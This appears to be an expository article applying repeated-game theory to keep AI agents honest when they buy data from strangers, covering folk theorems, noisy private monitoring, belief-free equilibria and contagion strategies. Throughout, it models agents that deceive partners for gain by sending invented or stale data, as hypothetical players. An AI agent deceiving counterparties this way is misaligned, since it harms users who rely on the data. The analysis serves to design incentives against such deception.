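# Sustaining honest AI agents through reputation under noisy private monitoring

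## Honesty as a repeated game among strangers

A reputation is what others expect of someone, based on how that person behaved before. It can keep people honest where courts and contracts do not reach, because a trader who cheats one customer may lose the business of everyone who hears about it. Economists study this effect with repeated games, models in which players face the same choice repeatedly and can base how they treat each other on past conduct. The same models apply to AI agents, programs that act for a user with little supervision, once those agents deal with one another. The version of the problem treated here is hard because there are many agents, they meet at random, and each has only its own imperfect evidence of how its partners behaved.

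Suppose an agent is writing a market report for its user and needs today's shipping prices. It finds a provider it has never dealt with and may never use again, pays one cent, and receives a file. The prices in it could be current, a month old or invented. Agents already make purchases like this over x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025. A server answers a request with a price, and the buyer's software repeats the request with a signed payment attached. Anyone can list a service under any description. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, collected 66.1 million x402 payments made by 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers from 23 March to 26 August 2026. The median payment was one cent, and just over half of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment between them. Of 136,646 buyers active in the 90 days to 21 June, only 3,656 bought anything in the next 30 days.

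Analysts disagree about how much of this traffic comes from AI agents. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported that the analytics firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million agent payments on one blockchain, Base. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis from the firm TRM Labs, found 198.9 million x402 settlements worth about $52.7 million on three blockchains, but concluded that most of the volume does not come from agents and that much of it is not commerce. The totals are therefore a poor guide to the size of agent commerce. Whatever the totals, the protocol matters to the theory because it allows tiny purchases from strangers, with nobody vouching for the seller. eBay is a human precedent, which Wolitzky (2022) uses as a case study in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the economic theory. Its buyers and sellers can live thousands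 of miles apart and often deal only once, and the law gets involved only when the cheating is egregious.

### The honesty game

The theory models such a meeting as a prisoner's dilemma. The game is symmetric if the two agents swap data instead of trading data for money. Each can be honest and send what it promised, or deceive and send something worthless that took no effort to produce. They choose at the same time. In each cell of the table, the first number is the payoff to the agent whose choice labels the row, and the second is its partner's.

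| | Partner is honest | Partner deceives |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1, 1 | −ℓ, 1 + g |
| Deceive | 1 + g, −ℓ | 0, 0 |

Each agent gets a payoff of 1 if both are honest and 0 if both deceive. An agent gains an extra g by deceiving an honest partner and loses ℓ by being honest with a deceiver, where g and ℓ are both positive. In a single meeting, deceit is therefore the better choice whatever the partner does, so two self-interested agents both deceive and get 0. The model also assumes that g is less than 1 + ℓ, so the pair's total payoff is highest when both are honest, and they can't do better by taking turns deceiving each other.

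In most real purchases, unlike in this symmetric game, only one side is tempted to cheat. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market where sellers can advertise high quality and deliver low, while buyers learn the truth only after paying and have no comparable way to cheat. Buyers in such a market can also punish a bad seller by staying away, which nobody will confuse with fraud. In the symmetric game, players can punish only by deceiving, so an onlooker may not be able to tell punishment from cheating.

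In the game, each agent also learns at the end of the meeting how its partner behaved. In practice, a stale price may be discovered within the hour, but a bad forecast takes months to show, and a fabricated detail in a long summary may never be found. The game also holds g constant, although a good reputation tends to attract bigger jobs. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) build their model of agent markets on the premise that the more business a reputation brings in, the more an agent can steal at once.

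### Patience, and what a watched pair can sustain

Repetition changes an agent's incentive to lie because a lie told now can lower its later payoffs. How much that matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight an agent puts on its next meeting relative to the present one. At δ = 0.99, the next meeting counts for 99% as much as this one, and the hundredth meeting from now for about 37%. One can also read δ as the probability that there will be a next meeting. Game theorists conventionally multiply the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ, so that an agent receiving 1 in every meeting forever has a total value of 1.

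An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Stricter versions also require every threat to be worth carrying out when the time comes.

Take two fixed partners who see everything the other does. Each is honest until one of them deceives, and from then on both deceive for ever. An agent that stays honest has value 1. An agent that deceives today collects 1 + g once and then nothing, which is worth (1 − δ)(1 + g). Honesty is the better choice when

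1 ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + g), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

If deceit doubles the payoff of a meeting (g = 1), the agents need δ of at least 0.5. If it multiplies the payoff by five (g = 4), they need 0.8. The threat is credible, since deceiving is the best reply to a partner that will deceive. If the liar can cheat for ten meetings before the first lie is discovered, the condition becomes δ¹⁰ ≥ g/(1 + g), which raises the required δ for g = 1 from 0.5 to about 0.93, and if lies are never discovered, no amount of patience is enough to keep the agents honest.

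This is the simplest case of a folk theorem, one of a family of results about what patient players can sustain. The classic version is in Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986). Call a set of average payoffs attainable if some pattern of play produces it and it gives every player more than that player could secure alone, which in the honesty game means more than 0. They proved that if players see all past actions, any attainable payoffs can arise in an equilibrium with credible threats once δ is close enough to 1. With more than two players, the theorem also requires a technical condition that in effect lets the group reward those who carry out a punishment. The game must also have no known last round. If it has one, both players deceive in that round whatever happened before, so they have no reason to be honest in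 the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Because the theorem covers "any attainable payoffs", honesty in every meeting is an equilibrium for patient players, but so are deceit in every meeting and countless mixtures of the two. The theorem does not explain how a group would reach the honest equilibrium. Wolitzky's survey borrows the term "missing choreographer" for this gap and mentions no work on whether it widens with group size in repeated games. Software agents might reach the honest equilibrium more easily than people if their developers all built in the same convention.

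### From pairs to a population

Now suppose there are N agents, where N is even. In every period they are randomly paired, and each agent is equally likely to meet any of the other N − 1. This is uniform random matching, the standard model of dealings among strangers.

Retaliation by the victim alone is almost useless here, even if agents recognise each other and each is dishonest only towards those that have cheated it. With N = 1,000, a cheat meets the same victim again once in 999 periods on average. At δ = 0.99, the discounted loss from all those future meetings is 99/999, or about a tenth of the payoff from one honest meeting, so the threat deters only lies that gain less than that. Two fixed partners with the same δ could stay honest with g as high as 99. To deter larger gains among strangers, third parties must also punish lies told to others, which economists call community enforcement.

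Third parties can punish only what they know about, and game theorists classify games by how players get that knowledge. Under perfect monitoring, every agent sees every action. Under public monitoring, all agents see the same signal, which may mislead them. In *Lectures 5–6*, from an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) gives the example of firms that each choose an output and then observe one market price, which depends on everyone's output and a random demand shock. Under private monitoring, each player gets its own signal and may not know what the others saw, as when each firm sets a price and observes only its own sales. Random matching normally involves private monitoring, because an agent gets some information about its own partner's conduct but none about other meetings.

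With perfect monitoring, honesty is no harder to sustain in a larger group. If every agent sees every lie and all agents lie from then on, a liar again loses 1 in every later meeting, so the threshold is g/(1 + g) for any N. Wolitzky concludes that there is no obvious reason for cooperation to be harder in large groups if everyone sees everything, but adds that this assumption is already strong for a small group and seems extreme for a large one.

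### When honest conduct looks like deceit

Even a perfectly public signal can be wrong. A server timeout can make a delivery look like a refusal to deliver, or an automated check can reject good data because of its format. To model such errors, we return to two fixed partners, but now neither observes the other's action directly. After each meeting, either both see a flag or neither does. A flag appears with probability d if either agent deceived, and with probability f, the false-alarm rate, if both were honest. The agents keep their old strategy and deceive permanently after the first flag.

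Let V be the value of the relationship while it is still honest. The agents get 1 now, and with probability 1 − f they carry on as before. With probability f they drop to 0 for good. So V = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − f)V, which gives

V = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

An agent that deceives gains g today and raises the chance of a flag from f to d. Honesty is worth it if

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(d − f)V.

With δ = 0.99 and f = 0.02, V = 0.01/0.0298, or about 0.34. The relationship loses about two thirds of its value even though nobody lies before the first flag. A false alarm arrives after fifty meetings on average, and every meeting after that is worth nothing.

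The second condition holds by a wide margin. For g = 1, it requires d to exceed only about 0.05, so a check that caught one lie in fifteen would deter lying. The punishment is far heavier than deterrence needs. More patience lowers V, because a patient agent cares more about the long stretch after the alarm, and V falls to zero as δ approaches 1.

The remedy is to forgive after a short punishment. Suppose that after a flag both agents deceive for just two meetings, ignore any flags raised during them, and then start over. With g = 1, d = 0.9 and f = 0.02, honesty remains the best choice at every level of patience in this table, and the relationship keeps nearly all its value.

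| δ | Value, permanent punishment | Value, two-meeting punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.96 |

Forgiveness has a ceiling, though. Wolitzky works out the best that two partners can do if they always act alike, by having each flag trigger permanent punishment only with some small probability, set just high enough to deter. In the notation used here the result is

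V = 1 − gf/(d − f).

With the numbers above, that is about 0.98. With a poorer check, say d = 0.3 and f = 0.1, it is 0.5. The formula does not contain the discount factor, so once the agents are patient enough for the scheme to work, extra patience does not increase this value, and only a better signal does. A more patient pair can punish less often, but each punishment then hurts them more, and the two effects cancel.

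The loss arises because a single flag for the pair does not show who lied, so the agents can punish deceit only by destroying value that belongs to both. If each agent instead has its own flag, raised with probability d if that agent deceived and f if it did not, the loss can disappear. In Wolitzky's example, the flagged agent pays a fine to its partner, and the relationship ends if it refuses. A fine of g/(d − f) is just enough to deter deceit, since deceiving then raises the expected fine by exactly g. With g = 1, d = 0.9 and f = 0.02, the fine is about 1.14, and an honest agent pays it after one meeting in fifty. It receives as much from its partner's false alarms, so on average neither agent loses anything.

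*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) turned this into a general theorem. With public but noisy signals, sufficiently patient players can again come as close as they like to full cooperation, provided that no deviation by one player produces the same pattern of signals as a deviation by another. The flagged agent can compensate its partner without money, by staying honest for a while as the partner deceives it.

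Large populations have a pressing need to tell agents apart. Among 1,000 agents there are 500 meetings in each period, and at a false-alarm rate of 2% the chance of a period with no false flags is about one in 24,000. A community that collapsed into deceit at the first flag anywhere would almost certainly do so in the first period. The theorem also holds the population size and signal quality fixed, and the patience it requires can depend on both. Wolitzky points out that even nearly uninformative signals suffice if δ is high enough, but this is little help to a growing population whose patience is fixed.

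### The question

N agents with discount factor δ meet in random pairs each period to play the honesty game. Each agent gets a noisy private signal of its current partner's action and may also have other information about that partner. The problem is to find which combinations of patience, population size, noise and information allow an equilibrium in which almost every meeting is honest, so that the average payoff is close to 1.

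Any useful answer has to consider patience and population size together, because a threat that works among ten agents at δ = 0.99 may be empty among ten million. The effect of noise depends on d, f and whether two agents' errors coincide. When signals are private, an agent that sees a flag cannot be sure that anyone else saw it, so it cannot count on others to join in a punishment. It also matters whether agents can recognize each other. In the simplest model, agents are anonymous and do not know whom they face. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, calls this an "ultra-low information benchmark", since people usually know something about the other party and its history. A record supplies such a history, and it may cover only what an agent did or also what its partners did to it.

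The last condition concerns who is in the population. So far we have assumed that all N agents respond to incentives, but some may be committed deceivers, which lie regardless of the consequences for themselves. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) proved in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* that cooperation in large anonymous groups is impossible when the number of such agents is uncertain in a sufficiently smooth way.

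## Why private, noisy observation makes punishment hard to coordinate

Two partners who share a public flag always agree about whether a punishment has begun, but they may disagree if each has only its own evidence of what the other did. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) traces the complexity of these games to the players' lack of common information. This problem arises even between two agents that never deal with anyone else.

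### How a threat unravels

Suppose agents A and B swap data. Each checks what it receives, with the same error rates as before (d = 0.9 and f = 0.02), but now only the receiver sees the flag. The errors are independent, so once we know what both agents did, A's flag does not help predict whether B saw one. Bhaskar and van Damme (1997) modelled a similar trade in goods that may spoil on the way, where the sender does not know the quality of the goods on arrival and the receiver does not know their quality when sent.

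*Topics in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) simplifies the problem by reducing the rest of the relationship to a single further choice. A and B first play the honesty game, here with g = 1. Then each decides whether to continue or quit. They get 3 each if both continue, 1 each if both quit, and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose they agree to be honest, and to quit only if they see a lie. If each sees the other's action perfectly, the agreement holds, because a liar gains 1 in the first meeting but then loses 2 when both quit.

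Now make the flags private, and let A see one. Under the agreement B is certain to be honest, so A starts with a probability of zero that B deceived. By Bayes' rule, the probability after the flag is

(0 × 0.9) / (0 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.02) = 0.

A has to attribute the flag to error. B does not know that A saw it, and B's own check on A's honest data raised a flag with probability only 0.02, so B will continue with probability 0.98. A can expect 0.98 × 3 = 2.94 from continuing and 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 from quitting, so it continues, just as it would have without the flag. But B can predict that A will ignore any flag, so B can deceive in the first meeting, gain 1 and lose nothing later.

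More accurate checks do not help unless they are perfect. Wolitzky proves that if false alarms have any positive probability, both agents deceive in the first meeting in every strict equilibrium (one where each agent's strategy is its only best reply). Even a one-in-a-billion false alarm is more likely than a lie that the equilibrium rules out.

In 1991, Matsushima proved an anti-folk theorem for the full repeated game, a result that no equilibrium of a given kind improves much on short-sighted play. As Wolitzky states it, the theorem assumes that the one-shot game has a single equilibrium, in which nobody randomizes, which is true of the honesty game. It also assumes that signals are independent given the actions, that every signal is possible after every action, and that an agent behaves the same way after any two histories that leave it with the same beliefs about what its partner has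 seen and done. Under these assumptions, the only equilibrium of the repeated honesty game without randomizing is deceit in every meeting, however patient the agents are.

### When both partners probably saw the same thing

The unravelling depends heavily on the agents' errors being independent. Suppose instead that A and B both read the same log of their exchanges. The log wrongly shows a fault in 2% of honest exchanges, and each agent separately misreads it one time in a thousand. If A sees a fault, there is a 95% chance that B saw it too.

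That is enough to restore the threat. Let x be the probability that B saw the fault. Quitting is worth x to A and continuing is worth 3(1 − x), so A quits once x reaches 0.75. A quits because it expects B to quit, even though it still does not believe that B lied. But if each agent misreads the log once in a hundred times instead of once in a thousand, x drops to about 0.67 and A ignores the fault.

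Economists call monitoring almost public when agents' private signals differ only slightly from a shared public signal. Wolitzky summarizes the work of Mailath and Morris, who showed roughly that an equilibrium for public signals survives these small differences if it is strict and each agent's behaviour depends only on a limited number of recent signals. In a strict equilibrium, a slight change in beliefs does not alter an agent's best reply. Limited memory keeps the change in beliefs slight because old disagreements drop out. Permanent punishment does not meet the memory condition, since one misread signal can leave partners permanently disagreeing about whether to punish. Wolitzky regards almost-public monitoring as a very special case, and the result does not help agents whose errors are independent.

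### Keeping the partner's conduct in doubt

With independent errors, A ignored the flag because it was certain that B had been honest. If A instead believes that B deceives with probability 0.01, the flag raises that probability to 0.31, and if A starts at 0.05, the flag raises it to 0.70. For A to have such doubts in equilibrium, B must actually deceive some of the time, and B will randomize only if it does equally well from honesty and deceit.

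Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, found a nearly efficient equilibrium, which earlier work had not shown to exist or ruled out. It requires small monitoring errors, patient players and a condition on the payoffs. Obara (1999) describes a construction of this type in which each agent chooses at random at the start whether to deceive permanently or follow a trigger strategy, staying honest until the first flag and deceiving from then on.

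To see how the choice works, let μ be the probability that B is still honest, and suppose errors are rare enough to leave out of the payoffs. If A deceives from now on, it gets (1 − δ)(1 + g) against an honest partner and 0 against a deceiver. If A follows the trigger strategy, it gets about 1 against an honest partner, and against a deceiver it loses (1 − δ)ℓ before it stops. With g = ℓ = 1, the two plans are worth the same when

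μ = (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.51 the threshold is 96%. Each agent can therefore start with the trigger strategy 96% of the time and leave the other exactly indifferent, and A will punish whenever a flag pushes its confidence in B below 96%. Greater patience makes the threat of punishment stronger, but it also makes the agent less willing to carry it out. At δ = 0.99 the threshold is only 1%, so an agent that is almost sure its partner has stopped being honest will still try honesty again, because a small chance of saving the relationship outweighs the loss from one bad meeting.

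The agents can avoid this problem by splitting one relationship into many. At δ = 0.99, they could treat every 68th meeting as part of the same strand and ignore what happens in the other 67. Within a strand, the discount factor is 0.99⁶⁸, or about 0.505, and the threshold rises to 98%.

In this approach, each agent has to keep track of what its partner probably believes, which depends on the whole history. Wolitzky, who counts a 2002 paper by Bhaskar and Obara among the key works on the approach, describes the constructions as delicate and hard to generalize. Obara's two-player equilibrium covers any prisoner's dilemma, but only if monitoring is almost perfect and symmetric.

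### Making the partner's history irrelevant

Piccione, and separately Ely and Välimäki, avoided these calculations by designing strategies that always leave the partner indifferent between its actions, so it need not guess what anyone else has seen. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call an equilibrium belief-free if each player's strategy remains a best reply whatever the other player's private history.

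The version in Wolitzky's lecture gives each agent two states. In the good state it is honest, and after a flag it moves to the bad state with probability p. In the bad state it deceives, and after a clean check it returns to the good state with probability q. Let G be A's value when B is in the good state and H its value when B is in the bad state. Indifference means that A gets the same from honesty and deceit in both cases:

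G = (1 − δ) + δ[G − pf(G − H)] if A is honest

G = (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ[G − pd(G − H)] if A deceives

H = −(1 − δ)ℓ + δ[H + q(1 − f)(G − H)] if A is honest

H = δ[H + q(1 − d)(G − H)] if A deceives.

With perfect checks (d = 1, f = 0), the solution is G = 1, H = 0, p = g(1 − δ)/δ and q = ℓ(1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.99 and g = ℓ = 1, B reacts to only about one lie in 99, since a patient agent loses so much from each reaction. With noise, subtracting one line of each pair from the other gives

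G = 1 − gf/(d − f) and H = ℓ(1 − d)/(d − f).

For d = 0.9 and f = 0.02, G is about 0.98, H is about 0.11, and both p and q are about 0.013. If both agents start in the good state, each has a value of about 0.98. Two partners with a shared flag reached this same ceiling, G, when they always acted alike. Here they reach it with private flags, whether or not their errors are correlated.

The scheme works only if G exceeds H, which requires fairly good checks. With g = ℓ = 1, d has to exceed f by more than 0.5. A check with d = 0.3 and f = 0.1 is therefore too inaccurate here, although it was good enough for a shared flag to preserve half the value of honesty. As checks become accurate, G approaches 1 and H approaches 0. Ely and Välimäki used randomizing strategies of this kind in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999) to show that patient players with accurate private signals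 can get any attainable payoffs. Ely and colleagues later found that the prisoner's dilemma is apparently an exception. In most other games, belief-free strategies support many outcomes but not all of them, even as the noise vanishes.

Indifference is also the main weakness of these equilibria. Against B's two-state strategy, A does equally well by always being honest, always deceiving or tossing a coin, so A has no incentive to react to flags in the way that keeps B honest. An agent that learned from its rewards would get the same reward whatever it did, so those rewards would not steer it towards the right p and q.

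The problem gets worse if, more realistically, an agent's payoff from sending real data varies slightly from one meeting to the next and only the agent knows by how much. An agent that was exactly indifferent now nearly always has a slight preference, and it acts on that preference instead of on an old flag. Barton (2026) proved in *(Ab)using Indifference* that if preferences vary privately in this way, and private signals are noisy and independent, belief-free equilibria can produce only the outcomes of one-shot play, which in the honesty game means deceit. This holds however small the variation is.

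This does not rule out every private-monitoring equilibrium. Barton notes that strategies close to those of the original equilibrium might still approximate its outcome, although agents would then care about each other's beliefs again. Equilibria like Sekiguchi's have a more natural interpretation, because a partner that deceives 4% of the time may simply have unusually high private costs 4% of the time. Wolitzky calls the issue subtle and not fully understood. Heller separately objects that belief-free equilibria are not evolutionarily stable, so a population that plays one cannot be relied on to drive out agents that behave differently.

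### Judging a long run of meetings

An agent can learn a good deal about a partner by counting flags from a weak check over a thousand meetings, even though the result of any one meeting is weak evidence. With d = 0.3 and f = 0.1, an honest partner sets off about 100 flags in 1,000 meetings, and a partner that always deceives sets off about 300. If A punishes only when the count exceeds 150, it will wrongly punish an honest partner in fewer than one in a million 1,000-meeting blocks.

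Review strategies use this fact by having the agents divide time into long blocks, count flags within each block, and reward or punish at the end. Matsushima added such a review phase to Ely and Välimäki's strategies. According to Ely and colleagues, this gave a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma with independent signals that are only minimally informative. Private signals even help here, because B cannot see A's count and learns nothing about it from its own checks, so B never knows when the count is low enough for a few late lies to be safe.

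Small-scale cheating is harder to catch. A partner that lies in 200 of the 1,000 meetings adds only about 40 flags to the expected 100, and will usually stay under the limit. Longer blocks allow a tighter limit relative to the expected number of flags. Over 10,000 meetings, a limit of 1,150 flags protects honest partners about as well, while a partner that lies in a fifth of meetings can expect 1,400. But agents must still care about what happens when the block ends. At δ = 0.99, a payoff 10,000 meetings away has practically no weight, while at δ = 0.9999 it has about 37% of the weight of a payoff today.

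If signals are correlated in arbitrary ways, an agent may learn something about its partner's count during the block, and the two may come to disagree about what they are supposed to be doing. Sugaya (2012) calls this coordination failure, and quotes Kandori's description of the folk theorem for such games as probably one of the best-known open questions in economic theory. Block constructions eventually led to a general answer for two players. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, shows that sufficiently patient players can approximate any attainable payoffs without talking to each other or using a shared random device.

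The theorem holds generically, meaning for all signal distributions except special cases that a tiny random change would destroy. It also requires each player's signal to have enough possible values, so a bare yes-or-no flag may be too coarse. An earlier version, *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2011), covers any number of players and uses a slightly different definition of what each can secure alone.

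Like the theorem for public signals, this one lets patience grow as far as necessary. For a given level of patience, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit that applies to public and private signals alike. Roughly,

gain from deceit ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs].

For a single flag, detectability is (d − f)²/(f(1 − f)), and the variance is that of an agent's payoff across meetings in equilibrium. A very poor check, with d = 0.11 and f = 0.1, has a detectability of about 0.0011. With g = ℓ = 1, payoffs lie between −1 and 2, so their variance cannot exceed 2.25. At δ = 0.99, the right-hand side is then at most 0.5. An agent gains 1 by deceiving an honest partner, which is more than this bound, so no scheme can sustain general honesty. In *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with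 Observation Errors*, Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues criticize existing results more generally for sustaining cooperation only in ideal situations.

### Telling each other what they saw

Punishment is easier to coordinate when agents can talk. After each meeting, they can all announce what their checks showed. These announcements are public even though the flags are private, so the agents can base punishments on them and use the methods that work for public signals. Wolitzky credits this approach to Compte and to Kandori and Matsushima.

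Agents may also lie about their flags. If A collected a fine from B whenever A reported a flag, A would report one every time. Kandori and Matsushima address this by making an agent's future payoff independent of its own report. With three agents, for example, C's check on B could decide whether B pays A the kind of fine that worked with public flags. C then gains nothing by inventing or hiding a flag. The scheme requires that, for any two agents, the signals of all the others can show that one of the two deviated, and which one.

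In Compte's technique, the agents pool evidence over a long stretch before acting on it, so mistaken punishments are rare enough to waste little value. The technique therefore relies less on finding someone to receive the fine. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, showed that with public talk, patient players can approximate any attainable payoffs that improve on one-shot play. The main requirement is that no action produces the same distribution of signals as a mixture of other actions. Alternatively, a mediator can collect the private signals and recommend actions. Aoyagi (2005) proved a folk theorem for that case, provided that the other players jointly monitor each player almost perfectly.

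In the three-partner example, C is indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so a small bribe from B would sway it. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2024), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, rule out such indifference by requiring that any deviation that matters, in action or in message, lowers the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount η. They prove a folk theorem under this stricter standard. One of its conditions is that a player strictly prefers its prescribed action at its best and worst outcomes. The honesty game meets this condition if η is no larger than g or ℓ.

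The conditions on signals are more demanding. A false report does not immediately lower the reporter's payoff, so the group can deter it only if it changes the overall pattern of reports. If signals are independent, a false report may leave that pattern unchanged. C could ignore its check and report a flag at random 2% of the time, and its reports would look exactly like those of a truthful agent with an honest partner. If signals are correlated, C's flag helps predict what others will report, and the group can reward reports that fit those of others. Strict incentives to tell the truth therefore depend on correlation, as almost-public monitoring did.

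### Why strangers are a different case

The two-player theorem can't be applied to every pair in a large population, because any two randomly matched agents meet again too rarely for retaliation between them to deter much.

Sugaya's version for many players would let the whole population punish a lie, but it leaves out some special cases, including random matching. Standard repeated-game models assume that every signal is possible after every action and that signals help to identify who deviated. Wolitzky points out that in the usual random-matching model, an agent observes an action either perfectly or not at all. When 1,000 agents pair off, agent A's evidence depends on its partner's action and is unaffected by what the other 998 do. If the agents are anonymous, A also can't tell which of the 999 others lied to it. A tiny random change to the signals would give A faint evidence about everyone,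 but random matching rules out that evidence by construction. A lie told to another agent can affect what A observes only by changing how A's later partners behave, and the folk theorem for random matching relies on this indirect effect.

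## Contagion: punishing the whole population for one lie

In the simplest version of the population problem, N agents meet in random pairs, without names, records or any way to talk. Each agent sees only what its current partner does, for now without error. A cheated agent can't find the liar again, but it can follow what economists call a contagion strategy, in which an agent is honest until a partner deceives it and then deceives everyone it meets. Those it deceives start lying too, and the original liar eventually runs out of honest partners. Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that this threat can keep a community honest even when each agent knows only its own experience.

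### How fast one lie spreads

Suppose one agent lies in round 1 and keeps lying. Its victim starts lying in round 2, when both of them almost certainly meet honest partners, so there are four deceivers after round 2 and eight after round 3. As Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, point out, the number can at most double in a round. Growth slows only when deceivers start meeting each other. If a share h of the population is still honest, an honest agent stays that way only if its partner is honest too, which has a probability of about h. The honest share therefore falls to about h² in the next round. With a million agents, the spread looks like this:

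| After round | Agents now deceiving |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | about 1,000 |
| 15 | about 32,000 |
| 18 | about 231,000 |
| 20 | about 650,000 |
| 22 | about 985,000 |
| 24 | almost certainly all |

In a population of a million, the first liar meets about 19.6 honest partners on average before honesty disappears, close to the base-2 logarithm of a million (19.9). A population a thousand times larger adds only ten rounds, because ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand.

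From the liar's point of view, contagion is like a delay of about log₂N meetings before anyone discovers the lie. When a liar could cheat one fixed partner for ten meetings before discovery, honesty required δ¹⁰ ≥ g/(1 + g). Here the condition is roughly

δ^(log₂N) ≥ g/(1 + g).

Camera and Gioffré derive the exact minimum δ, which rises with g and N. For g = 1, the table compares this minimum with the δ needed for retaliation by the victim alone, which requires agents to recognize each other.

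| N | Minimum δ, contagion | Minimum δ, victim alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 1 million | 0.965 | 0.999999 |
| 1 billion | 0.977 | 0.999999999 |

For δ near 1, δ^(log₂N) depends only on the product (1 − δ) log N. Wolitzky therefore states the condition for honesty as (1 − δ) log N tending to zero, and calls it quite permissive. For any fixed δ, agents gain by lying once the population is large enough, but at δ = 0.99 and g = 1 this would take more than 10²⁰ agents.

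### Why a victim might not punish

These numbers hold only if victims carry out the threat. Take a million agents with g = 0.2 and δ = 0.99, and suppose A meets a liar in round 1. The threat requires A to start lying in round 2, although its next partner is almost certainly honest. If A lies, there will be four deceivers after round 2, and if A stays honest for one more round, there will be three. The difference delays the collapse by log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 rounds, so A can expect to exploit 0.42 more honest partners, gaining 1.2 from each. Discounted over the 18 or so rounds until then, that gain is worth about 0.41 now, while A gives up only 0.2 by staying honest in round 2. A therefore prefers to slow the contagion, and if victims do that, the original threat is not credible.

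A would punish if ℓ, the loss from being honest with a deceiver, were large enough. But the chance that A's next partner is the original liar is only one in a million, so ℓ would have to exceed 200,000. Kandori's theorem avoids the problem by assuming that ℓ is large enough for the given g and N. Camera and Gioffré show that ℓ ≥ N − 2 is always enough. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, calls the ℓ required in large populations implausible. The problem arises only when the gain from lying is fairly small. With g above about 0.7, even a very patient victim in a large population would rather take the gain at once.

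A's reasoning also depends on its belief that only one agent lied in round 1. If A thought everyone else had lied at the same time, it would be willing to lie too. Sequential equilibrium, the standard this literature applies to threats, rules out that belief because it treats unexpected lies by different agents as independent accidents.

### Restarts and threads

*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) removed the need for a large ℓ by making the punishment milder. In its first scheme, all agents see the same random number in each round and use it to return to honesty together with probability 1 − q. Victims gain less from slowing a contagion that will probably end soon anyway, so these restarts make them more willing to punish. Restarts also weaken the deterrent, so Ellison had to show that some q makes victims willing to punish and still deters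 lying.

He sets q so that an agent that has seen no lies is exactly indifferent between telling the first one and staying honest. Once other agents are deceiving, each additional deceiver does less damage, because many of the agents it would reach will meet deceit anyway. An agent that was indifferent to starting a contagion therefore strictly prefers to join one that is already under way.

In the example, permanent contagion leaves an agent indifferent at δ = 0.912. With restarts, a future round of punishment matters only if no restart comes first, so the effective discount factor is δq. At δ = 0.99, the agents need q = 0.912/0.99, or about 0.92, which means a restart in about 8% of rounds. A's benefit from slowing the contagion then drops from 0.41 to about 0.09, so A now prefers to take the 0.2.

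Ellison's second scheme needs no public random number. The agents split time into separate threads, like the strands used by the two very patient partners with private flags, so a lie in one thread doesn't affect the others. With nine threads, the discount factor within each is 0.99⁹, or about 0.914, just above the required 0.912.

Both schemes need fine coordination, since agents must see the same random number or count rounds in the same way, and the number of threads depends on δ. Another drawback of threads is that they never recover after a lie. Min's slides of the same title also cover an extension in which one fixed restart probability works for all sufficiently patient agents. Wolitzky considers the realism of both schemes debatable.

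### When only one side can cheat

In the honesty game, punishing is always profitable because deceit is the better action whatever the partner does. A buyer that has been cheated in a market with dishonest sellers does not always gain by punishing. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, study a game in which a seller chooses high or low effort while a buyer chooses an expensive or a cheap product. If the seller makes high effort and the buyer chooses the expensive product, each gets 2. The seller can raise its payoff to 3 by secretly making low effort, which leaves the buyer with −1. A buyer that chooses the cheap product gets 1 if effort was high and 0 if it was low.

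Suppose there are 1,000 buyers and 1,000 sellers, and one buyer receives low effort from its seller in round 1. The buyer concludes that one seller cheated, and it has a 0.999 probability of meeting a different seller next. Its expected payoff is 1.997 if it buys the expensive product again and 0.999 if it switches to the cheap one. Switching would also turn another seller dishonest and make the buyer's later meetings worse. The buyer therefore has no reason to punish, now or later, however patient it is.

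Deb and González-Díaz solve this by delaying the punishment. In a long first phase, which builds trust, sellers exert high effort and buyers keep buying, even from sellers that cheat them. In a shorter second phase, sellers exert low effort while buyers still choose the expensive product. After that, honest trade continues indefinitely. A buyer that met a cheat in the first phase switches to the cheap product when the second phase begins.

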